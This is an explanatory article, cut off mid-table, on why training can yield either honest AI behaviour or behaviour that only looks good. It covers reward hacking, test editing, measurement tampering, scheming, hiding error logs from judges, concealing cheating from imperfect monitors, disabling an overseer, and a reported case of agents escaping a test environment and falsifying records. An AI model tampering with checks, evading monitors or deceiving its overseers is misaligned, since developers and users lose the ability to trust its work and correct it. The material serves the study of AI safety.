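# How the same training data can produce good behaviour or behaviour that only looks good

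## Why training data can fit two different policies

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained model behaves in situations that its training did not cover. Developers choose the examples and the scoring but do not write out the resulting behaviour, and a set of scored examples is almost always compatible with more than one way of behaving elsewhere. Two explanations for a high score are especially important for AI safety. The model may be doing what its developers wanted, or it may have learned to pursue high scores, through honest work where that is easiest and through tampering or deception where they work better. Researchers disagree about which to expect from capable systems, and good performance in training does not settle the question.

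### How training shapes a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the network's outputs score better. In supervised learning, the score depends on how closely each output matches a supplied label, such as the word "cat" for a photograph. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. The training algorithm then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Developers of language models use both methods. A model's policy is the rule it ends up with for turning a situation into an action or an answer.

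Labels and rewards come from an overseer, which is whatever judges the model's behaviour during training. It can be people, computer programs, other models or a mixture. An overseer can seldom score the outcome itself, though games and mathematical proofs that a program can check are exceptions. Elsewhere, as Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), developers rely on indirect evidence. They check whether a function passes some test cases, which doesn't show that it always behaves as intended, or they count the minutes that users spend on a website as a substitute for measuring satisfaction. A measurement is anything the overseer sees and scores in place of the outcome, such as a test result, a sensor reading or a written report.

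There is often another step between the judgement and the model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback, to capture the user's intentions, and then training a policy by reinforcement learning to optimise that function. This fits the policy to an estimate of the user's judgement, and that judgement depends on what the user could see.

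### What a finite set of examples leaves open

The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives a simple example of this problem. Suppose a classifier learns to tell pictures with cats from pictures without them, and its training pictures show only house cats and dogs. Most people would call a lynx a cat, but the training pictures don't determine whether the classifier should. A rule that accepts every feline and a rule that accepts only house cats both classify the whole training set correctly.

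The point holds for any training set. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the training situations, π(s) the action that policy π takes in situation s, and R(s, π(s)) the score for that action. If two policies π and π′ satisfy

R(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) = R(sᵢ, π′(sᵢ)) for every i from 1 to n,

then the scores give no ground for preferring one to the other, however much the two differ elsewhere. The equation does not even require them to act alike in training; it is enough that the scoring misses the difference. Something other than the scores has to decide between them, such as the training method's own tendency to find some policies before others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

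*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known examples of machine learning systems producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. These cases have an obvious fix, which is to move the coin or break the link between hospital and disease so that the wrong policy scores worse.

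The remedy is much weaker when the policy has learned to target the scoring itself. Suppose developers ask a coding agent, a language model that can read files, change them and run programs, to fix a fault in a piece of software. They judge the result by the software's tests, the logs that record errors while it runs, and the agent's final report. One policy, the intended generalisation, fixes the fault, and it actually behaves well both in training and in new situations. Another, the measurement-corrupting generalisation, makes the tests, logs and report all indicate that the fault is gone. This policy still makes a real repair when that is the surest way to produce such evidence, as when the fault is simple and a programmer reads every change.

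| Situation | Policy that fixes the fault | Policy that makes the measurements agree |
|---|---|---|
| In training: simple fault, and a programmer reads every change | Fixes the fault and reports the fix | Fixes the fault and reports the fix |
| After training: hard fault, the agent can edit the tests, and nobody reads the changes | Keeps working, or reports that the fault remains | Edits the tests, removes the errors from the logs and reports a fix |
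| After training: nobody scores the work | Fixes the fault | Unclear, because there is no score to aim at |

More training on simple, closely watched faults does not separate the two policies, because both keep earning full marks. Harder faults do not separate them either if the overseer scores repairs by the same tests, logs and reports, because a policy that aims at those measurements does as well as one that aims at the repair. A training example separates the two only if the overseer can find out whether the fault is gone and the agent does not expect the check. Højmark and colleagues make the more general point that broader training data is the usual remedy for a wrong target, but a policy that correctly anticipates the grader earns high reward on the new data too, so training does not penalise it.

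If the measurements contain no errors that reward the measurement-corrupting policy, the data favour neither that policy nor the intended one. The argument therefore does not show that training will produce the measurement-corrupting policy.

The coding example is close to what current systems already do. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that they routinely write the expected test answers into the program, train on the test set, and play down problems. Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes such behaviour mostly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. Højmark and colleagues describe two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood trained on coding tasks graded only by unit tests. Both learned to modify the test files. These cases show that models cheat when training rewards it. It is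 harder to know whether a model that cheats has a general policy of corrupting measurements or only a few bad habits, and Redwood itself calls the present pattern somewhat incoherent.

### Christiano, Ngo and "follow instructions"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Some come from a wrong objective, and others from an overseer who lacks the resources to check the true objective often. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, discussed the choice between good and bad generalisation in an early blog post, "Two kinds of generalization". His *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a fuller account of what could go wrong, in two stories.

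In the first story in *What failure looks like*, AI systems pursue what people can measure. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, so automated law enforcement ends up creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. The second story is about policies that seek influence. A search over policies that understand the world well may find some of these, and they would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

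About two years later, in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, criticised the first story. He and Christiano debated it in the comments, where Christiano said he was agnostic about whether AI systems would optimise the measured objectives from their training, unrelated values that arose during training, or some mixture.

Ngo had taken the claim to be about single tasks, where a system trained to reduce crime learns to reduce reported crime. He doubted this because developers could not collect enough examples of tasks that take months or years for the data to determine such a specific motive. He expected them to train models on a wide range of instructions instead, largely in simulation. He thought this would give enough data for models to learn the motive "follow instructions", which has no strong bias towards whatever is easy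 to measure.

Christiano replied that following instructions has the same ambiguity. One very natural version of "follow instructions" is "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly", which was the generalisation he had meant. Another comment in the thread describes how a large language model such as GPT-3 could be trained on instructions by setting it tasks in plain language and rewarding it when a person thinks it has succeeded. This training fits both a model that aims to follow the instructions and one that aims for a high rating. Christiano also didn't think it helped that long tasks differ from short ones, since long tasks would be equally unfamiliar to a model with either motive. He added that a model seeking a high rating might aim at the numbers that enter the training algorithm, at the stored dataset, or at the sensors that produce the data. The coding agent, for example, might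 want a high recorded score or might want the tests to show a pass.

Ngo found this more plausible than the version he had attacked, because a model could pick up such a motive in many kinds of training. But he pointed to evidence that arrives later. Training feedback has to be produced with limited effort, whereas society can put far more effort into judging a system already in use; he imagined whole academic disciplines studying it for years. If a model does well on those more intensive checks without having trained on them, that rules out the most straightforward form of "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly". The greater the gap between the two sorts of check, the fewer bad motives satisfy both.

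Christiano expected a smaller gap, because developers would adjust training until systems also did well on the later checks. He also described a case he considered much better than the real situation, in which overseers train on human judgements made after one week, evaluate on judgements made after one year, and care about judgements made after a hundred years. Even then, he saw a significant chance of systems that work over the year but not indefinitely. Ngo's argument does seem strong against a model that aims narrowly at its training score, but it is weaker against one that aims more broadly to look good to whoever is judging.

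Evaluation was also central to Christiano's view because both of the bad generalisations in his stories lead to behaviour that looks good over long horizons. He held that nobody can therefore train directly for the good generalisation, or even compare techniques by how well they generalise. If a company compares two training methods by using tests, logs and reports to check how many of each agent's repairs have held after a year, it learns only how many appear to have held. Neither man thought the question was settled. Christiano said that he often argued against pessimists that the chance of a good generalisation, if people really try, is at least 25% or 50%, and that he was equally happy to argue that it is at most 50% or 75%.

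### Reward hacking, reward-seeking, tampering and deceptive alignment

Discussions of the problem often conflate four things that can occur separately. One is reward hacking, the act of scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. A model can do this without understanding rewards or graders. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit targets for points, and never finished the race. Similarly, a coding agent may have a fixed habit of hard-coding the answers to faulty tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "reward hacking" for rote patterns of this kind and distinguishes them from motives that concern reward itself.

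Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a disposition, measured by the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The boat is not a reward-seeker on this definition. A coding agent that never cheats may well be one, since a reward-seeking agent can go through its whole training making only honest repairs if a programmer reads every change. The disposition becomes visible when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but attached data show that the grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from late in a training run without safety training, satisfies the grader instead of the user. The disposition can also vary with the setting, so a model may reason about graders in long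 coding tasks but hardly at all in ordinary chat.

Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once so that together they falsely indicate a good result. If a coding agent edits the tests but leaves the error messages in the logs, the failure is still visible. To study the problem, they wrote thousands of short programs about a vault that at first contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" act on the vault, and three measurements then check for a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that the other two checks always succeed. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive.

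Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. They call it a real positive when the measurements are positive and the diamond is in place. Their datasets also contain trusted data, which are easy examples where the measurements always match the outcome, as they do for the coding agent's simple and closely watched faults. A classifier can fit the trusted data perfectly by learning to recognise either diamonds or vaults where every check succeeds.

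Deceptive alignment, also called scheming, is a third policy that fits the same training data. A deceptively aligned agent behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim later. It might fix every fault and never touch a test file, because high scores protect it from modification and lead to its wider use. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include this. They call reward-seeking instrumental when a model pursues approval for the sake of another objective, and terminal when approval is the end in itself. Redwood Research treats schemers as a separate category and adds the possibility of a "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motives that together score about as well as any single one. Schemers and terminal reward-seekers can behave differently when they have a chance to tamper unobserved. An agent that wants only the present score has every reason to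 tamper, while a schemer may refrain if discovery would reduce its influence later.

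## The picture of two humps, with numbers

Two very different policies can both score well while the policies between them do badly. In the picture, policies lie along a horizontal line according to how far they tamper, from complete honesty on the left to complete tampering on the right, and height shows the measured score. On the left, a coding agent that fixes the faults it can and reports the rest scores high. An agent that edits the tests but not the error log scores much lower, because a programmer who compares the two will reject the work. Further right, an agent that makes the tests, the logs and the report all agree scores high again.

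Each region of high scores is a hump, and the low ground between them is a valley. The overseer sees a policy's score (its height) but not its position on the line, so moving from the left-hand hump to a slightly higher right-hand one looks like progress.

### A toy model

Some numbers make the drawing more precise. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real system. Let t run from 0 for an honest policy to 1 for complete tampering. The measured score S and the true value V are

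S(t) = 0.8(1 − t) + a·t − k·t(1 − t)

V(t) = 0.8(1 − t).

The term 0.8(1 − t) is the score from real repairs. An honest agent (t = 0) fixes 80% of the faults, and this share falls to zero as the agent shifts its effort to tampering with the evidence (t = 1). The term a·t is the score from false evidence, so a is the score of an agent that only tampers. It is high if the agent is good at tampering and the overseer has no independent way to check the outcome. The last term is the score lost to contradictions in the evidence. Its size depends on k, which grows with the overseer's chance of noticing a contradiction and with the penalty for one.

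The factor t(1 − t) is zero at both ends because an honest agent creates no false evidence and a complete tamperer leaves no true evidence, so the evidence doesn't conflict in either case. For example, suppose a fault remains and the agent falsifies each of two measurements independently with probability t. The measurements then disagree with probability 2t(1 − t), and deducting one point for a disagreement gives the last term with k = 2.

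More measurements make nearly complete tampering riskier. If an agent falsifies each of n measurements independently with probability t, the probability that they disagree is 1 − tⁿ − (1 − t)ⁿ. When t is 0.9, this is 18% for two measurements and 65% for ten. An agent that always falsifies every measurement produces no disagreement in either case.

| a | k | Score at t = 0 | Lowest score | Score at t = 1 |
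|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.395, at t = 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.755, at t = 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8, at t = 0 (no valley) | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.019, at t = 0.625 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3, at t = 1 (no valley) | 0.3 |

With a = 1 and k = 2, complete tampering scores 1.0 and honesty scores 0.8, although the true value of complete tampering is zero. With a = 0.3, the model is too weak to tamper well, and even its best attempt scores far lower than honest work. If k = 2, the curve still has a small hump at the right, because complete tampering scores higher than partial tampering even when the model does it badly.

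### When the valley disappears

The slope of the score is

S′(t) = a − 0.8 − k(1 − 2t),

which is zero at t* = 1/2 − (a − 0.8)/(2k). There is a valley only if t* lies strictly between 0 and 1, and this happens when k is larger than the gap between a and 0.8. For a = 1, that means k must exceed 0.2. If k is below 0.2, even the first bit of tampering earns more than it costs, and so does every further bit. At exactly 0.2 the ground is level at t = 0 and rises from there. Small steps then lead all the way from honesty to complete tampering, and the score never falls on the way to warn anyone.

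If there is a valley, the starting point matters, because training changes a model in small steps. With a = 1 and k = 2 as before, agents at t = 0.3 and t = 0.6 both score 0.44 under the same scoring rule, but small uphill steps lead the first to honesty and the second to complete tampering. The dividing point is the bottom of the valley, t* = 0.45. A lower k moves it to the left, to 0.3 if k = 0.5 and to 0.1 if k = 0.25, so fewer starting points lead to honesty.

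This gives some reason for optimism about a model that learns honest habits while it is still weak. Suppose that a rises from 0.3 to 1 as the model becomes more capable, and that k stays at 2. Honesty is no longer the highest point on the line, but the points around it are still lower, so small steps do not lead away from it. This argument depends on k staying high. A more capable model would probably also be better at keeping false evidence consistent, which lowers k as a rises.

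Punishing contradictions more severely also has a limit. At t = 1 the last term is zero for any k, so the score is a. A larger k deepens the valley, but lowering the far hump requires better information about the outcome. That information is hardest to get where the overseer makes systematic errors, which are mistakes that follow a pattern a model can learn.

### A switch without failed attempts

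A model that understands its situation might also get from one hump to the other without trying the options in between, by working out what each option would score and choosing the best one. Christiano described such a case in a 2022 exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. In his example, the overseer corrects a model whenever it tries to hack its reward, but a smart enough model can incapacitate the overseer. Developers then see good behaviour until the model is able to do this, and its first attempt succeeds.

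Simple arithmetic shows why the change could be so sudden. Suppose honest work scores 0.8, a successful attempt to disable the overseer scores 1 and a failed attempt scores 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected score is p, so a model that maximises its expected score makes no attempt until p passes 0.8. If failure scores −1 instead, the expected score is 2p − 1, and the model waits until p passes 0.9. Harsher punishment therefore delays the first attempt, but that attempt is then more likely to succeed.

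Only the model's opportunities need change at the moment of the switch, not its policy, so its earlier good behaviour gives no warning.

Christiano nevertheless thought that researchers could study this in advance. They could build small systems with deliberately weak overseers, so that a model could defeat its overseer without posing a danger outside the experiment. If models behaved well for most of training and then switched to reward hacking once that earned more reward, the experiment would have reproduced the abrupt transition, and researchers could test whether a proposed remedy prevents it. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking this way, and he put the chance at over 50% for deceptive alignment, if it turns out to be a problem. He saw no reason why an AI takeover driven by reward hacking would happen before people had seen either failed attempts in the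 real world or models suddenly overpowering an overseer in the lab.

He also noted that language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which acts as a kind of implicit human supervision and complicates the experiment. A remedy that relies on human evaluators might therefore work with every artificially weak overseer and fail only when models become more capable than people. The model in the experiment has to be smart enough to understand what it would gain by overpowering its overseer, without simply behaving as human writing suggests it should.

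Alfour doubted that such results would carry over to real systems, and expected people to dismiss them because they came from a laboratory. Christiano thought the leading AI companies would find them convincing if there was also evidence that existing systems had a real chance of succeeding. One of his remaining worries was that everyone might accept the demonstration but still have no good remedy, so development would pause only briefly.

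Current agents do make failed attempts to hide their actions. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, recounts that the agents wrongly expected the benchmark's scorer to audit their transcripts, and looked for ways to falsify the record. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The agents also discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning.

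This tampering came from the middle of the line, and it was incomplete and easy to find afterwards. It supports Christiano's expectation that there will be warnings, at least for agents that misjudge which checks they face. It is weaker evidence about models that predict those checks correctly, because they would have less reason to attempt tampering that would fail.

In another of Christiano's stories, AI systems reach the far hump more gradually. They sometimes do things that look good but turn out badly, such as investing in what they know to be a Ponzi scheme. People respond with better sensors and more checks, which work for a time. But AI does a growing share of all work, human checking cannot keep up, and eventually the systems can deceive every sensor at once. In the toy model, each repair raises k or lowers a, while growing capability lowers k and raises a.

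### What an imperfect monitor rewards

Developers often use a monitor, which is a program or second model that checks an agent's actions for violations, and lower the reward when it finds one. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates. The agent earns a positive reward for completing a mission and a negative one when the monitor detects a violation of the safety rules, but the monitor misses some violations. If breaking the rules yields more expected reward than following them, even after penalties, training can favour a policy that treats the rules as obstacles over one that treats them as evidence of what the developers want.

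In a simple version, let an agent complete its mission with probability v if it breaks the rules and h if it follows them. A completed mission earns 1, and the monitor detects a breach with probability d and deducts a penalty P. Breaking the rules pays when

v − d·P > h.

With v = 0.9, h = 0.5 and P = 2, a breach is worthwhile for the agent when the detection rate d is below 0.2, so a monitor that catches 30% of breaches deters them. If the agent learns during training to avoid detection and the rate drops to 10%, the same penalty no longer deters breaches. On Baum's analysis, this is how more training can make a system less safe. Better monitors help, but the agent can keep learning to evade them.

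If d·P stays above v − h throughout training, the incentive to break the rules never appears. The inequality compares only the heights of the two humps. Whether training gets from one to the other depends on which behaviours the agent tries.

Hochberg gives a more detailed account of that process. His agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that a task is impossible. A completed task earns 1, cheating has a cost b, and concealment costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability p and concealed cheating with a lower probability q. If the developer withholds the reward from every cheat that the monitor catches, open cheating pays 1 − p − b on average and concealed cheating pays 1 − q − b − c. Concealment is therefore the better way to cheat whenever

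p − q > c,

that is, whenever it avoids more in lost rewards than it costs.

Giving up on a task that honest work cannot solve earns no reward. When concealed cheating is a better option than open cheating, the penalty therefore stops cheating on such tasks only if q > 1 − b − c. If cheating and concealment each reduce the net reward by 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. Below that rate, concealed cheating replaces open cheating, the monitor can raise fewer flags, and the developer may conclude that the penalty has worked.

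Hochberg's learning process has no valley to cross, unlike the toy model, which moves in small steps along a line. Hochberg's process follows the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which an action becomes more frequent as long as it scores above the agent's average. If the agent conceals its cheating even occasionally, and this scores best, training can make concealed cheating more common directly. The low score of clumsy cheating doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't have to go through a clumsy stage first.

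The starting point then mainly affects how long the change takes. The time until concealed cheating overtakes open cheating grows with the logarithm of their initial ratio, so it takes three times as long if concealed cheating starts a thousand times rarer than open cheating as it does if it starts ten times rarer. A penalty could therefore appear to work for much of a training run and then fail. In simulations with a learning rule closer to how real models are trained, very rare concealment did not always spread before the run ended.

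In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) examine whether larger penalties can make up for rare checks. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. The evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to know in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty and no frequency of audits will deter every type. The toy model has the same limit at t = 1, where no value of k makes a difference.

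Auditing can also mislead the people who do it. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger audits deter some agents and push those that still violate the rules to hide more, so the chance of catching a remaining violator can fall as audits get stronger. Gans and Holden think the July agents faced too small a penalty. OpenAI's grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the disqualification the agents expected could take away no more than that credit, so on a task with no permitted solution, trying to cheat was never worse for them than stopping.

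Experiments partly support these models. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes training with detectors meant to catch deceptive answers, using a dataset of 65,000 synthetic conversations. Training with accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, but with poor detectors over 80% of the responses were deceptive. A detector that catches even polished lies lowers *a*, the height of the far hump, while one that catches only clumsy lies just deepens the valley.

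But an imperfect monitor can still be useful. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, reports that penalties reduced it more than screening did at several levels of monitor accuracy, although some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. The inequalities describe which behaviour earns the most reward, and a model may finish training without finding that behaviour.

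### Peaks in score and clusters of outcomes

So far a hump has meant a peak in the score, a policy that scores better than similar policies. It could also mean a group of similar policies that training is likely to produce. If a developer repeats the same training many times with different random choices, most of the resulting models might behave in one of two ways, with few in between. The two kinds of hump need not match. Training may never produce a policy that would score very well, and it may produce one of two equally good policies 99 times out of 100.

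In the toy model with a = 1 and k = 2, many training runs start at points spread evenly between t = 0 and t = 1 and move uphill in small steps. Of these runs, 45% end in honesty and 55% in complete tampering. If the runs start evenly between 0 and 0.3 instead, all of them end in honesty, although the score still has both peaks. With k lowered to 0.25, two-thirds of these same starting points lead to tampering.

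Christiano's rough percentages are estimates of how likely a good generalisation is, and measuring scores alone could not confirm them. That likelihood depends on the training method and on where the model starts, including any preference for simpler policies.

Researchers have to repeat their training runs to see clusters of outcomes. *Steering RL Training* calls multiple seeds critical for judging a remedy. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. An average over seeds can hide the clusters. Ten models that each cheat on half of their tasks have the same average cheating rate as a group of five that always cheat and five that never do, but only the second group has two humps.

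There may also be more than two clusters. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against a deception detector in a coding environment where models naturally learn to hard-code answers to test cases. They sort the possible outcomes into honesty and two forms of deception that evade the detector. A single scale from honest to dishonest would not distinguish these two forms.

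### Where the picture misleads

Real models have billions of parameters, and a valley on one line through such a space may have a way around it. Adding a single dimension to the toy model is enough to show this. Let u, from 0 to 1, be the agent's skill at keeping evidence consistent, and suppose that this skill reduces the loss from contradictions:

S(t, u) = 0.8(1 − t) + a·t − k(1 − u)·t(1 − t).

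At t = 0 the score is 0.8 for every value of u, because an honest agent has no false evidence to keep consistent. Training does not punish the skill, and ordinary work may well develop it, since a programmer also needs to know how a code change will affect the tests and the logs. With a = 1 and k = 2, the valley disappears once u reaches 0.9. An agent can therefore stay honest while u rises, then move to complete tampering without its score ever falling. This level path followed by an upward slope joins the two humps that looked separate on the original line.

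Researchers use the term mode connectivity when a path of roughly equal performance links two good settings of a network's parameters. A commenter on an experiment in which models learned harmless reward hacks suggested looking for such a path. Take the parameters θ₀ of the original model and θ_H of the model that learned to hack, and begin with the straight line between them,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_H.

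The next step is to bend the line until all the models along it follow ordinary instructions well, and then measure how much each one hacks. The commenter predicted that, if the hacking also persisted after training on a more balanced dataset, it would increase smoothly along the path while capability stayed about the same. Even if this is right, the path would be level only in how well the models follow ordinary instructions. An overseer who punishes clumsy hacking might still give the models in the middle a low score.

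The drawing also gives each model a single position, but a model can behave differently from task to task. Hochberg's agent does this whenever it has some idea which tasks it can solve. If w is the chance that a task is impossible and e is the effort honest work takes, the expected value of honest work is (1 − w)(1 − e). The value of concealed cheating doesn't depend on w, so cheating becomes the better choice once w is high enough. In one of his worked examples, the agent starts to conceal when it estimates w to be above 8%. On easier tasks the penalty does restore honest work, so a developer who examines only those tasks will find nothing wrong.

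Baum raises a similar concern about alignment training, which teaches a model to follow safety rules. If an agent can tell this training apart from its training on tasks, it may learn to follow the rules in only one of the two settings. It could then explain a rule correctly when asked, but break it in the middle of a task.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to reward hacking, gave coding agents a specification and a test that contradicted it. Without further guidance, two Claude models followed the specification. The other five models tried to pass the test, and cheated in 88% of their episodes overall. Adding just one sentence about which instruction had priority stopped the cheating in all 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

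Some agents justified cheating by calling the tests "the source of truth", and others by treating the rule against cheating as one for "the normal case". Baum argues that training for reward can favour this kind of motivated reasoning even if the reward never assesses the reasoning directly. Training reinforces all the thoughts and actions that led to a high score, so it can reinforce an argument for ignoring a rule along with the violation itself. The experiment does not establish that the agents acquired their excuses this way. However, the five models are hard to place on either hump, because one added sentence was enough to turn frequent cheating into honest reports.

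## How judges who see only part of the outcome reward deception

In the toy model, the far hump was high because false evidence earned a high score. When people judge, that score depends on what they can see and what they infer about the rest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an early case in which researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera. From that angle the claw seemed to be holding the ball, so the people watching rewarded the policy.

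### What happened and what the judge believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases mathematically. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a reward function, or reward model, from people's choices between pairs of attempts at a task. Unlike earlier analyses, it does not assume that the judge sees everything that happens.

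In their model, an attempt passes through a sequence of states s, such as the condition of a computer after each command. The judge sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file. From these the judge forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have produced the log. The true return G(s) is the total value of what happened, by the judge's own standards. Since the judge doesn't know s, the best available figure is an average over the possibilities:

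G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every s′.

The judge tends to prefer the attempt with the higher G_obs, more reliably when the difference is larger. Enough comparisons determine G_obs for every attempt, up to a constant. Standard RLHF treats these values as the true return.

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the average return the judge believes it achieved. RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. In the two-hump picture, J_obs is the height and J is the true value.

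### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can make two kinds of error about an attempt. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy does, they account for the whole gap between appearance and reality:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

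Lang and colleagues compare a policy π with π*, the policy that is best by true return. They define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The judge overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The judge underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves less.

Their main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks best to the judge but is not optimal, and the optimal policy π* does not look best. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the left side of the equation above is larger for it. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. The other condition in each definition, a higher J_obs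 for deceptive inflation and a lower J for overjustification, is already met.

In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave childhood examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it, which is overjustification because it slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents' television. Filan suggested that overjustification might have some value for people designing the next generation of agents, because it keeps them informed.

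Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons said the definitions were meant to cover behaviour that an agent finds by trial and error, without any model of the judge's mind. The claw policy would count, although it is very different from a deceptively aligned agent.

The theorem concerns the policy that looks best after unlimited comparisons, and a real training run may end well before reaching that policy. In the model, the judge weighs every possible explanation of a log. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad.

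### An agent that hides its error messages

In one of the paper's examples of this incentive, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the judge would subtract a further 1 if it discovered the concealment.

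Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent either hid a failed CUDA installation, for a return of −5, or never tried to install CUDA, for a return of 1. A judge who considers these equally likely estimates the return at −2, which is higher than the −4 for a failure the agent admits.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return J | Return the judge believes, J_obs |
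|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Honest logging is the best policy, but the judge rates hiding errors higher. The judge overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 on average and doesn't overestimate the honest one, so hiding errors is a case of deceptive inflation.

More suspicion removes the incentive. If p is the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure on seeing a quiet log, and r is the extra penalty for hiding it, hiding looks better than honest logging whenever

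p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. If the judge minded concealment more, so that r = 5, a suspicion of 50% would be enough to remove the advantage. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the learned policy switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

But a judge's suspicion can also make an agent behave worse when it has nothing to hide. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values that policy at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the likely error has a true return of −2.5, and the judge also values it at −2.5, so RLHF selects it. In this failure, called overjustification, the agent attempts an installation it should have skipped, because skipping it looks like a cover-up.

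A judge who knew the agent's exact policy would avoid both problems. If the agent always hides its failures, this judge would be certain that the quiet log in the first case meant failure, and would value the hiding policy at its true 3.0. During training, judges don't know the exact policy, and it changes as they judge it.

### The 2024 experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces models that mislead real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They could reliably check the answers against the judgments of people who had no time limit with the passages, and the programs against an average of 34 tests each.

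The models were small for the time, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one to general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because human judges in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' work before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten.

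| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward fitted to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

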